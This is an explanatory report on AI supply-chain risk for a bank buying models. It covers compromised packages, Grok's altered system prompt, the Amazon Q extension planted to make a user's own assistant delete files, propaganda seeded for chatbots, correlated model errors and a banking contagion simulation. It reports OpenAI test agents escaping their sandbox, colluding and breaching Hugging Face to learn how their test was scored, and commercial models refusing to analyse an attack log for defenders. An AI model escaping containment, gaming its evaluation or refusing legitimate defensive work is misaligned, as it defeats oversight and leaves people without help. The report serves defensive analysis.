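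AI contributed more this time, because the company had given its agents a token with far more power than they needed. Engineers made the same mistake with ordinary automated accounts long before AI agents existed, but an agent that writes code for many projects gives them a new reason to grant broad access. LiteLLM at first suggested instead that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had caused tokens to end up in the gateway's logs, where the attacker found them. Two days later, the company warned that some of its early assumptions had been wrong or incomplete.

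The attack illustrates Meiklejohn and colleagues' point that a signature does not show how someone produced the signed file. Provenance might have helped, since Help Net Security reports that the container image's build record listed Berri-AI as the source. A buyer's software could have compared that name with the correct one and rejected the image.

The same check would have failed in May, when attackers took over the release workflow of TanStack, a collection of tools for web developers. According to The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026), the attackers published malicious packages with valid provenance records under SLSA, the framework that Google had recommended to model makers. The packages came from TanStack's own pipeline, so their names were not misspelt.

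### Tensorlake's eleven minutes

Tensorlake sells sandboxes, isolated environments where customers can run AI agents and the code those agents write. On 8 October, Socket's *TensorLake npm SDK Compromised in ChainDrop Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Attack* (2026) reported malware in version 0.5.144 of Tensorlake's package on npm, the main registry for JavaScript. Developers use the package to connect to the service.

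The sandboxes gave no protection, because the malware ran when a developer installed the package on an ordinary computer. Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) reports that the malware looked for publishing tokens, cryptocurrency wallets and the configuration files of AI development tools. It could use a stolen publishing token to corrupt the victim's packages. Under some conditions, revoking a stolen GitHub token would trigger code designed to erase the victim's files.

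Researchers detected the release about 11 minutes after its publication. The package averages 12,000 downloads a week, so it would normally have had about 13 in that time. LiteLLM averages 23 million a week, so the October release's 104 minutes on PyPI correspond to about 240,000 downloads, again including older versions. Several security companies spotted that release within six minutes, according to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026), but PyPI took more than another hour and a half to quarantine it.

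### OpenAI's test agents at Hugging Face

In July, AI agents broke into the model hub Hugging Face. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack that began with a malicious dataset, which ran the attacker's code when Hugging Face's systems processed it. The agents then collected credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. The company's log of the attack contains more than 17,000 events.

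Hugging Face did not know who had launched the agents when it published this account on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that they were probably its own. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model had escaped from the isolated environment of a cybersecurity test, and that no human directed the attack. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated independently and reported in August that about 700 of the test's roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another but had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR concluded that the main purpose of the attack was to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

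The agents gained access to some internal datasets and several of the company's credentials. Hugging Face "found no evidence of tampering" with the models, datasets and applications it hosts for the public. It was more definite about its own container images and software packages, which it said were "verified clean". The company did not explain in its disclosure how it checked the hosted models. One way would be to compare each file's hash with one recorded before the attack, provided the intruder could not have changed the record too.

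METR's conclusion suggests that tampering is less likely, since a backdoor in a public model would not have helped the agents understand the scoring. That reasoning would not apply to a human intruder who got the same access and wanted to corrupt a model. If the vendor downloaded its base model before July, the attack could not have affected its copy, and comparing that copy with the file now on the hub would show whether anyone had changed the hub's file since.

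Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) calls the Hugging Face breach one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack. Hugging Face considers AI platforms "uniquely exposed" through the systems that process their data, but Elastic (2026) calls the route "familiar". Any website that accepts files from strangers has to keep those files from running code. AI added the ability to carry out thousands of actions in one weekend without a human operator.

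AI also helped the defenders. A language model that sorts security alerts flagged the intrusion, and other models reconstructed it in hours instead of the usual days. The commercial models Hugging Face tried first refused to analyse the attack log, because their safety filters couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, one of the Chinese models that CAISI has tested, on its own servers.

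### Attackers who use AI

Criminals and governments use AI too. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* that Amazon has linked a surge of attacks on open-source packages to a North Korean group. The article warns that generative AI is already changing what malicious packages look like, and that attackers are starting to probe AI-based coding systems.

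Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious npm Dependency Linked to AI Assisted Commit Targets Crypto Wallets* (2026) describes more than 60 packages that ReversingLabs attributed to North Korean hackers. Leftover prompts in the code suggest that the hackers wrote some of it with a language model. In February 2026, one of the packages entered the code of an automated trading agent through a change reportedly co-written by Anthropic's Claude Opus. ReversingLabs believes that attackers increasingly design packages so that AI coding assistants will select them.

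If this is right, attackers no longer have to fool a person into choosing their package. But the only evidence that an assistant chose this package is a single change that a human co-authored, and human developers also install malicious packages that look useful. To show that assistants make the problem worse, someone would have to give developers and assistants the same tasks and count how often each picks a malicious package.

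### Old methods with more to steal

Most of these attackers used old methods, mainly stolen credentials and corrupted releases of trusted software. Credentials stolen in one attack often made the next one possible. Akamai traces the March campaign from Trivy to a Checkmarx code scanner, then to LiteLLM and Telnyx. Of these four, only LiteLLM is mainly an AI product. BoostSecurity sees the Trivy attack as a repeat of an attack on another GitHub tool a year earlier.

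The May campaign was similar. SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* (2026) counts more than 170 compromised npm packages and two on PyPI. TanStack and UiPath, which automates office work, account for 107 of them, or about 60%. The campaign also hit packages from the AI developer Mistral AI and from Guardrails AI. These cases are therefore no evidence that attackers break into AI suppliers more often than into other software suppliers. Comparing the two groups would require the number of attacks per supplier in each, which nobody has published for these campaigns.

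The incidents are better evidence that attackers have more to gain at each point, one of the meanings of "amplify". LiteLLM's gateway put the keys to many model providers in one place, and its agent platform held a token that controlled the company's code. The bank's old rule-based program would have needed neither. Conventional tools can have just as much access, as Trivy's users discovered, so how much more attackers gain depends on which tools a company adds and how much access it gives them. A bank that buys one model and runs it without a gateway or agents may give attackers very little more to gain.

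In September, attackers compromised two packages from MemTensor, which makes a memory system for AI agents. SC Media's *MemTensor npm, PyPI packages compromised with cross-platform credential stealer* reports that the malware in one of them also exposed users' prompts, including any passwords in them. Prompts can reveal more than an ordinary program's inputs because people tell an assistant things they would not type into a payment form. The attackers still used an old method, corrupting a software update.

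The trading agent case is a better candidate for a new kind of supply-chain weakness than the Hugging Face attack, if an AI assistant did choose the malicious package. The Hugging Face attack is new because of who carried it out, not because it exploited a new weakness. None of the published accounts of these attacks describes altered model weights or poisoned training data, which are the strongest candidates for new weaknesses.

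### Thefts that people notice, and changes that they may not

Attackers may have altered models without being detected, because a well-made backdoor in a model's weights gives package scanners and users much less to notice than malware that steals passwords. Such malware has to run unfamiliar code and send the results somewhere, and security companies scan new packages for this behaviour. The malware used in March also crashed a computer. *TeamPCP strikes again* (Satou, 2026) describes the April compromise of Xinference, a package for running models, which was discovered after users reported suspicious behaviour. TeamPCP denied responsibility and blamed a copycat.

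Suppliers also have a practical reason to announce a theft, because only their customers can replace the stolen passwords. A supplier that suspects someone has altered its model may spend months trying to confirm it and never find anything definite enough to publish. Most of these reports come from companies that sell tools for finding malicious packages, so the reports tend to cover that kind of attack.

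The public record can't establish how common altered models are, because people may notice and report alterations less often than thefts. As a hypothetical example, suppose attackers commit 100 thefts and alter 20 models in one year, and people notice and report 90% of the thefts but only 5% of the alterations. The record would then show 90 thefts and one altered model, just as it would if attackers had altered only one model and someone had reported it. The actual record does show that theft is common, and that attackers who want credentials don't need a new method to get them.

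LiteLLM's second compromise shows how long an intruder can go unnoticed. The attacker had an owner's access to the company's code from 10 October, but the attack became public only on 21 October, after the attacker released malware that security companies recognised within minutes. The attacker also deleted the records of the release, which made the investigation harder, though LiteLLM has since reconstructed what happened. An attacker who stole nothing and made one small change to how the gateway chose between models might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

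A thief can also use stolen credentials to alter a supplier's products without anyone reporting the change. The MemTensor malware looked for Hugging Face credentials, among others. If a stolen token lets its holder upload files, the thief can replace the publisher's model with an altered one, much as the March attackers replaced LiteLLM's package after stealing its publishing credentials. So when a supplier tells the bank that its credentials were stolen but its products are unaffected, the bank should ask which files the thief could have changed and whether anyone has compared them with copies from before the theft.

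## Incidents in which a supplier-side change altered what an AI system said or did

Users can sometimes see the result when someone on the supplier's side changes what an AI system says. This happened with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Anyone on the social network X can tag @grok in a post and get a public reply. On 14 May 2025, Grok answered questions on unrelated subjects with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that one person had asked about a baseball player's salary. Another had asked how often the television company HBO had changed its name, according to SpaceDaily.

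xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the bot's system prompt, the standing instructions that guide a chatbot's answers. Someone changed the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, to make the bot give a specific response on a political topic, according to the company's statement, which Gizmodo quotes. On this account, nobody had to retrain the model or touch its weights.

xAI did not name the person responsible. It said that someone had circumvented its review process for prompt changes, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports. It also promised checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without a review. That suggests an employee, or somebody using an employee's access.

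The change visibly affected only some users. *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’* (Wiggers, 2025) describes Grok raising the topic in replies to dozens of posts on X, in certain contexts. The replies continued for "a few hours", according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). People noticed quickly because the replies were public and plainly off the subject. When one user asked about the obsession, Grok replied that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the topic. This was weak evidence by itself, because chatbots often invent explanations for their own behaviour. xAI later confirmed that there had been an instruction, but called the change unauthorized.

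Platformer reports that someone then deleted many of the replies, and that xAI left reporters' questions unanswered for more than a day before explaining what had happened. The Decoder (2025) adds that xAI had given the same explanation for an incident in February. It also reports that Grok had questioned the Holocaust's death toll and that xAI had not clarified whether the May change caused this. A bank could similarly learn that its vendor's instructions had been wrong for a few hours without being able to tell which payments this had affected, unless it had kept its own record of each decision and the instructions in force at the time.

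xAI has since published Grok's prompts on GitHub. A prompt is ordinary text, so outsiders can spot a suspicious line in it, but only if the published version is the one the company is running.

### The Amazon Q extension

Amazon Q Developer is an AI coding assistant that many programmers use through an extension to the code editor Visual Studio Code. In July 2025, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, released version 1.84.0 of the extension with an intruder's malicious code in it. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the automated build system's configuration contained a GitHub token with more access than it needed. The intruder used the token to add the code to the extension's public repository, and the code was then released automatically. LiteLLM made much the same mistake with its agents' token 15 months later.

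The intruder wanted to delete users' files and cloud resources, according to Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised* (2025). The public vulnerability record in Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217* states that the code ran when the extension started and tried to call Q Developer's command-line tool. The intruder apparently intended the victim's own AI assistant to carry out the deletion.

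The attack failed because the intruder made a syntax error, so the call to the assistant never went through. AWS says the code therefore changed nothing in any customer's systems. The company replaced the token and released a clean version, but it had not stopped the malicious version from reaching customers. A more careful intruder with the same access might have succeeded.

On 23 July, AWS said that security researchers had reported an "attempted" modification and that the issue had affected no end users. But by 25 July it had acknowledged that it distributed the malicious code with the extension. It told customers to remove every copy of 1.84.0, including versions others had built from it.

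If the attack had worked, developers would soon have noticed their missing files. Someone with the same access could instead have made the assistant suggest slightly less secure code. Developers in Oh and colleagues' experiment often accepted such code.

### Propaganda written for chatbots

The people behind the Pravda network publish web pages that a chatbot may find when it searches for an answer, and they don't need a password or token to do this. The pages it finds become part of its operating environment, which makes their publishers suppliers, although no AI company chose them.

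NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) describes about 150 sites that republish claims from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. The sites published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet one of the English-language sites averaged only 955 visitors a month. This is why several research groups think the sites are meant to be read by machines. Leaked documents show that a different Russian organisation, the Social Design Agency, proposed creating about 200,000 web pages for Germany, partly to "train" six AI platforms, according to Glavcom's *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи*, which relays a Bloomberg investigation.

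NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It prompted each chatbot three times about each claim, with a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a request from someone trying to produce misinformation. The chatbots repeated the claim in 33.55% of the 450 answers, refuted it in 48.22% and did neither in 18.22%.

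These figures don't show that the Pravda network caused the errors. Only 56 of the 450 answers linked to one of its false stories, while about 151 repeated a false claim. Two of the chatbots never cite sources, so they may have used the network without showing it. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim but warned readers to be cautious.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower rate. They asked four chatbots the same 13 questions four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four cited a Pravda site in support of a false claim.

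All 34 citations appeared in answers to narrow questions about stories that mainstream outlets had barely covered. The three questions about widely debunked claims produced none. Alyukov and colleagues therefore blame "data voids", topics on which a search finds little reliable information, and see little evidence that Russia has successfully "groomed" the models. They argue that a network deliberately exploiting these gaps would concentrate on obscure topics, whereas Pravda copies almost everything. But this copying also fills the gaps, whether or not the network's owners planned it.

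The paper describes its study as preliminary. The 416 answers consist of 32 answers to each of only 13 questions, so the 5% could easily have been different with other questions.

### Why later tests disagree

Four more studies have since tested how chatbots handle propaganda, using different questions and definitions of failure. Maristany de las Casas investigated four chatbots for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) in *Talking points* (2025), and Odessa Journal gives the figures. Lasi.lv's *Pētījums* reports that the British think tank Demos tested five models on claims from a sanctioned Russian organisation set up in 2021 by Yevgeny Prigozhin, former head of the Wagner mercenary group. NewsGuard and the US broadcaster NPR tested six chatbots for NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) tested Claude Sonnet 5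 and Mistral Large for *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026).

| Test | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ISD, from Odessa Journal | Neutral, biased and manipulative | 18% of answers cited Russian state or pro-Kremlin sources |
| Demos, from Lasi.lv | Based on 50 claims from one organisation | 16.6% of answers used its material in a way that could spread propaganda |
| NPR | Neutral and leading, on 15 recent false claims | About a quarter of answers failed to refute the claim properly |
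| GDI | Chosen because mainstream coverage was missing | About 70% of answers repeated the claim, with or without a warning |

Much of the difference comes from the questions asked. In ISD's test, about 25% of answers to manipulative questions cited such sources, compared with just over 10% for neutral ones. The definition of failure also matters. If GDI had counted only claims that a model presented as true, its 70% figure would have fallen to about 20% for Claude and 34% for Mistral. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimates in *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* that people in the EU get at least 500,000 Russian-influenced chatbot answers about Ukraine a month. Any such estimate depends on the share of answers that are influenced, which these tests don't establish.

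Only NPR compared the chatbots with what people would otherwise have used. The chatbots left false claims unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results, though the AI summaries above those results did so more often. The test had only 30 questions, all in English, but it is evidence against the idea that chatbots necessarily amplify propaganda.

Most of this evidence concerns pages that a chatbot finds while answering. Miller, who co-wrote the Demos study, stresses in *AI Manipulation* that this method works without changing the model.

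*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's DFRLab research group, searched for the network's pages in the Common Crawl web archive, a common source of training data. The archive had 37 English-language Pravda articles in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 pages a year later. DFRLab could not test whether models had learned from them, because the large open model it used has a knowledge cutoff of December 2023, before most of the pages existed.

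That model could complete an article from the Russian state broadcaster RT almost word for word when given its opening sentence. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times. But the model reproduced nothing from Pravda, another Russian operation, which had nearly 10,000 pages in the archive. So DFRLab's statement that training data "has already been compromised" is better supported for RT than for Pravda. Completing an article from its first sentence also doesn't show that a model will assert the article's claims in answer to a question.

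Blocking Pravda sites may not keep their false claims out of a chatbot's answers, because Pravda copies its claims from elsewhere and the chatbot can find them on sites that nobody has blocked. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes removing Pravda domains from the model's training data. When GDI blocked a list of 191 sites from Claude's searches, the number of answers drawing on those sites fell from 30 of 34 to one. The number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly differed (10 in one condition and 13 in the other), though the test was too small to settle the matter.

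A payment fraudster could exploit the same weakness if the bank's assistant searches the web for information about a recipient before an analyst approves a large transfer. Little is written online about a newly registered company, and its owner can fill this data void with a few favourable websites. Well-known falsehoods attract fact-checkers, but nobody is likely to fact-check the fraudster's company before the bank pays it. When a writer for UTS (2025) informally retried two of NewsGuard's questions about well-known falsehoods in November 2025, ChatGPT and Copilot called both claims false and linked to fact-checks.

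### No confirmed backdoor in production

None of the incidents described so far is a confirmed case of a backdoored model secretly making wrong decisions in production. The accounts come from suppliers' notices, security companies' reports and the press, not from a systematic search of incident databases, so a published case may be missing.

To confirm such a case, an investigator would have to show that the behaviour was in the weights, that somebody put it there deliberately, and that it changed real decisions. Neither of the closest cases meets all three conditions. The insecure code that CrowdStrike got from DeepSeek-R1 came from the model itself, but nobody has shown that anyone intended it. Somebody did change Grok's answers deliberately, but they did it through the prompt and in full public view.

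How much this absence means depends on how likely a case is to become public. If each case had a 50% chance, five cases would leave only a 3% chance that the public had heard of none. If each had a 5% chance, even 58 cases would leave about a 5% chance that the public had heard of none. Both rates are invented, but the lower one may be closer for a subtle backdoor, because a wrong decision usually looks like an ordinary mistake, and a bank that found the backdoor might prefer not to announce it.

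It is also possible that hardly anyone has tried, since the incidents involving Grok, Amazon Q and LiteLLM show that attackers or insiders have had easier routes.

### A change that nobody would notice

The Grok and Amazon Q changes were clumsy. The change that would harm the bank most would act rarely and target only a few payments. Suppose the bank screens 100,000 payments a day. If someone altered 10% of its decisions, and customers or analysts recognised one in ten of these as wrong, the bank would get about 1,000 complaints on the first day. If the change instead released one fraudulent payment a day, and somebody recognised such a payment only 1% of the time, the first complaint would take 100 days on average. At £10,000 a payment, the bank would have released about £1 million by then.

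Even that complaint would probably not expose the change. People suspected the supplier at once in Grok's case because the replies were so strange and so many people could compare them. The bank's decisions are private, and every screening system misses some fraud, so an investigator would have no reason to suspect the vendor until several bad payments turned up with something in common, such as the same phrase in the reference field.

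## Simulations of many organisations relying on one AI supplier

So far, the fraudulent payments have all gone through one bank. If the vendor sells the same model to many banks, someone who alters it changes decisions at all of them at once. The banks may also lose a safeguard, because the recipient's bank may stop a transfer that the sender's bank released if the two screen it with different models, but if they share a model, the second check mostly repeats the first.

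There is no public record of a corrupted model doing this across a banking system, so researchers use mathematical models and simulations. The results depend on the assumptions, and some of the assumptions below are much more plausible than others.

### Two firms and one ranking

When many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy every field planted with the same crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that monoculture can do harm even if the algorithm never fails and is more accurate than the people it replaces.

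In the model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or buy a more accurate ranking from a vendor that sells the same ranking to both firms.

If both firms bought the ranking, the one that hires second gets the second name on the list, because its rival has already taken the first. With its own evaluator, it would often get its first choice, because the two firms' lists would often have different people at the top. Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that when two equally accurate lists differ in this way, a first choice is better on average than a second choice. The second firm therefore prefers its own list if it is as accurate as the shared one.

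As the vendor's ranking becomes more accurate, it reaches a point where a firm whose rival uses it would do equally well with the ranking or with human evaluators. At that point, both firms would do better if they both went back to human evaluators. Changing its own list would not hurt a firm, and its rival, now less accurate, would leave better candidates behind. If the vendor's ranking improves slightly more, each firm does better by buying it whatever the other does, but the two firms together still hire worse people than they would have without it.

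This doesn't apply directly to payment screening. The harm arises because two firms cannot hire the same person, whereas banks do not compete for payments. An independent second opinion is still valuable there.

The harm may also be small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on how much total welfare a related hiring market can lose, and concludes that monoculture in that market does not seem to pose "a grave risk to the overall welfare". It leaves open how large the loss can be in other models.

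*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) simulated hiring using 20 language models' ratings of real CVs and job descriptions. Firms were least likely to hire the best candidates when they all used the same model. They did best when each used a recent model from a different company, even though these models agreed with one another more than randomly chosen ones did, so accuracy mattered more than diversity in that comparison. Candidates who found jobs, however, got jobs they liked better when all firms used one model, because the same people received several offers and could choose among them.

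### How often different models make the same mistake

Banks that buy models from different suppliers are less independent than they might expect, because the models often make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. If they had picked among the wrong answers at random, they would have agreed about 13% and 33% of the time.

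Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. A Google model and a model from the firm Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two. This could be one of the hidden interactions that Hopkins and colleagues describe.

The pattern persists in newer models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better, on 400 pairs where the right choice was known. Each was correct 91% to 93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they always err together. Hossain and colleagues convert this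 into an equivalent number of independent judges,

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation. For these three, that is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. A set of ten judges, made from five smaller open-weight models with two styles of prompt each, was worth about 3.5.

This number measures how much independent information the judges provide, and it does not predict how accurate their majority vote will be. The majority vote of the three leading models was correct on 93.3% of the pairs, slightly better than their individual average of 92%. Weaker models made quite different mistakes from the leading ones, but a mixed panel of eleven was right less often (91.5%), so a buyer who mixes models to gain independence can lose accuracy.

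Adding more models of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves this for models whose hidden scores follow bell curves with a common correlation ρ. As the number of models grows, the error rate of their majority vote approaches

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ),

where α is the accuracy of each model and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. If each model is 90% accurate and ρ is 0.5, the vote is wrong about 3.5% of the time however many models take part. With no correlation, the error rate would approach zero.

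Even a perfect method for choosing among models' answers fails when every model is wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on 17 of them (5.2%). An estimate based on correlations between pairs of models was only about 2.3%, so comparing models two at a time understates how often they all fail together. Because the 5.2% figure rests on only 17 problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%.

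Votes can also discard a correct answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. *Hidden Clones* (2026) combined 17 models that answer questions about images, including five from one family. On 2.5% of the questions, the best model was right, but the five models' shared errors helped to outvote it.

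None of these models had been tampered with, as far as anyone knows, and none of the tests involved payments. The results are still relevant to a bank that buys a second model to check the first. A fraudster with a backdoor in the first model also has to get her payment past the second. If models that haven't been tampered with make the same mistakes, she can test payments on a similar, publicly downloadable model and send the bank the ones that model fails to flag.

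### Three models and a majority vote

Suppose the bank buys three payment models and releases a payment when at least two of them approve it. Each model has a 1% chance of being compromised, independently of the others, and a compromised model approves whatever the attacker wants. The chance that the attacker controls at least two is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%.

That is about 34 times safer than relying on one model. The risk would be even lower if unrelated attackers compromised two of the models, because their triggers would differ and each payment would fool only one model.

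Now suppose that all three vendors fine-tuned the same base model, which has its own 1% chance of carrying a backdoor that survives fine-tuning. The chance of a corrupted majority becomes

1 − 0.99 × 0.9997 ≈ 1.03%.

The bank pays for three models but is about as exposed as it would be with one. This is a realistic possibility because measured downloads and fine-tuned models are concentrated on a few sources, and the formula for independent suppliers does not account for it. The bank would have to ask each vendor which base model it used.

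Replacing one of the three models with one built on a different base hardly helps under majority voting, since the other two can outvote it. It helps a great deal if the bank releases a payment only when all three approve. The attacker must then compromise both the shared base and the replacement model, and the chance of that is about 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. However, this rule also delays more legitimate payments. If each model wrongly holds 1% of them, independently of the others, the bank would hold almost 3%, or nearly 3,000 a day out of 100,000, compared with about 30 under majority voting. The stricter rule therefore makes more sense for the £4 million transfers than for the £40 ones.

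### A compromise that spreads through 220 simulated banks

*Cyber-Financial Contagion* (Leytes, 2026) simulates what happens to a whole banking system when someone compromises an AI supplier. The simulated system has 60 suppliers and 220 banks, with 2,476 links between suppliers and banks and 1,400 debts between banks. The average bank uses about 11 suppliers. The typical supplier serves 32 banks, but the largest serves 194.

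The suppliers, banks and links between them are all synthetic. Leytes generated them from probability distributions chosen to look realistic. Each supplier has a criticality score, and suppliers with higher scores tend to get more banks as customers.

The simulation starts with one compromised supplier and repeats the following steps each day for about a month:

- *Infection.* Each compromised supplier has a 10% chance of infecting every other supplier that serves one of the same banks. It has an 18% chance of recovering, after which it is immune.
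- *Impairment.* Every bank has an impairment score between 0 and 1. A compromised supplier may raise the score of each bank it serves by 0.10 to 0.35. This is more likely if the bank depends heavily on AI and on that supplier.
- *Default.* Once a bank's score reaches 0.4, the banks exposed to it suffer losses. A bank defaults if these losses exceed 94% of the capital it must hold.

Leytes ran the simulation six times for each starting supplier, 150 times in all, and averaged the results by tier:

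| Starting supplier | Suppliers infected at the peak | Banks impaired at the peak | Banks that default | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most critical | 43 | 128 | 8.1 | $1,612 billion |
| Middle tier | 22 | 71 | 1.4 | $194 billion |
| Least critical | 6 | 12 | 0 | about $0 |

The mean loss for the most critical suppliers was about 8.3 times that for the middle tier, although their criticality scores were only about 3.1 times as high and they impaired only 1.8 times as many banks. Most of the difference comes from defaults, which were nearly six times as common. A bank fails once its losses pass a threshold, and its failure brings other banks closer to theirs. According to Leytes, the most critical suppliers also tend to serve more of the very large banks, whose failure spreads further.

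When Leytes compromised ten of the least critical suppliers at once, only about 27 banks were impaired and the mean loss was close to zero. He concludes that the concentration of suppliers matters, rather than their number.

### What the simulation assumes

The simulation's result depends heavily on its rule for infection between suppliers. The average supplier shares a bank with about 41 others, so a single compromise soon reaches most of the 60. Leytes acknowledges that real intruders also move through shared code and login systems. The Trivy attackers, for example, reached LiteLLM through its release pipeline, which did not require the two to have customers in common. Running the simulation without infection between suppliers would show how much of the $1,612 billion depends on this rule.

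The default rule also seems implausible for a bank whose only problem is bad software. Suppose a bank has lent $100 million to another bank, and the borrower's impairment score rises to 0.4. The simulation assigns the lender a loss of $22 million (100 × 0.55 × 0.4), even though the borrower has not missed a payment. Poor fraud screening can cost a bank money, but it does not normally leave the bank unable to repay 22% of its debts.

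Leytes treats corrupted decisions, outages and stolen data as the same kind of impairment. Of the simulation's simplifications, this one matters most for whether decisions can be trusted. In an outage, the bank knows that the system is down and can hold payments or have people review them, but it keeps relying on a corrupted model because nothing appears to be wrong. An 18% daily chance of recovery means that a supplier stays compromised for five or six days on average, which is plausible for an outage but probably far too short for an unnoticed backdoor. The simulation may therefore exaggerate how far a hidden compromise spreads and understate how long it lasts.

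Leytes works for NICE Actimize, which sells fraud-detection software to banks. He states that none of the numbers is a forecast for a real institution. The numbers also don't show that AI suppliers are more dangerous than other suppliers, because the only AI-specific part of the three rules is the score for how much a bank depends on AI. The same program could simulate a compromised payroll or cloud company.

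Making the simulation realistic would require data on which banks use which suppliers, and for what. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), which draws on a survey of financial authorities in 19 jurisdictions, reports that these authorities' monitoring is still at an early stage. The board, which coordinates such authorities internationally, finds that the supply of chips and cloud services for generative AI is highly concentrated, but that financial firms so far appear to make only limited use of generative AI for critical functions. Supply appears to be less concentrated for older kinds of machine learning, which many banks use to screen payments.

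### Whether a large supplier is safer

A large supplier can afford security staff that 50 small ones cannot, so relying on one supplier might make a compromise less likely, although a compromise would do more damage. The Financial Stability Board accepts that well-resourced outside providers can make financial firms more resilient.

The best available data concern cloud computing. In *The drivers of cyber risk*, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2020) analysed the costs of 3,228 cyber incidents, the ones with enough information in a database of more than 100,000. Incidents, especially small ones, cost less in sectors that used more cloud services. Costs were also lower in sectors with more IT specialists and more staff training. The financial sector was attacked often but had below-average costs, which Aldasoro and colleagues attribute to its spending on security.

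This is only indirect support. The study measured cloud use as the share of businesses in each of 11 sectors that bought cloud services, averaged over 2005 to 2012, so it does not show whether an attacked firm used the cloud. Sectors that use more cloud services also tend to employ more IT specialists, which makes the two effects hard to separate. The study measures the cost of incidents that happened, not how often suppliers are compromised. Aldasoro and colleagues themselves expect dependence on the cloud to increase the risk of extreme losses as providers become more important. In their data, costs were about 2% higher for each additional linked incident.

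Suppose 100 banks each use a different small supplier with a 2% chance of being compromised in a year. On average, two banks are affected each year, and the chance that ten or more are affected in the same year is about 1 in 30,000. If all 100 banks instead use one large supplier with a 0.5% chance, the average falls to half a bank a year. Each bank is four times less likely to be affected, so it has good reason to switch. But about once in 200 years, all 100 are affected together. The switch makes the banking system worse off on average only if a joint failure costs each bank more than four times as much as a separate one would.

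Leytes's results suggest that losses could grow this steeply, but they depend on his rules for infection and default. His comparison of one large supplier with ten small ones also assumes that the compromise has already happened, so it leaves out any advantage the large supplier may have from better security. But a supplier serving 100 banks is also a more attractive target than a supplier serving one. If the extra attacks raised its risk from 0.5% to 2%, that advantage would disappear.

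Sharing a supplier could help banks notice a corrupted model. In the earlier example, an attacker released one fraudulent payment a day and the bank waited 100 days on average for the first complaint. If the attacker did the same at 100 banks, the banks together would receive about one complaint a day. But each bank would see only its own complaints, so somebody, such as the vendor or a regulator, would have to collect them to see that they involved the same model.

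## What buyers report doing, and what each safeguard certifies

Banks that share a supplier can pool their complaints only if they know they share it. Many organisations may not know whether they share suppliers. In the survey behind their white paper, Plexal and GCSCC found that 78% of respondents' organisations had limited or partial visibility of their AI supply chain, and that 28% had changed vendors because of problems with trust or compliance.

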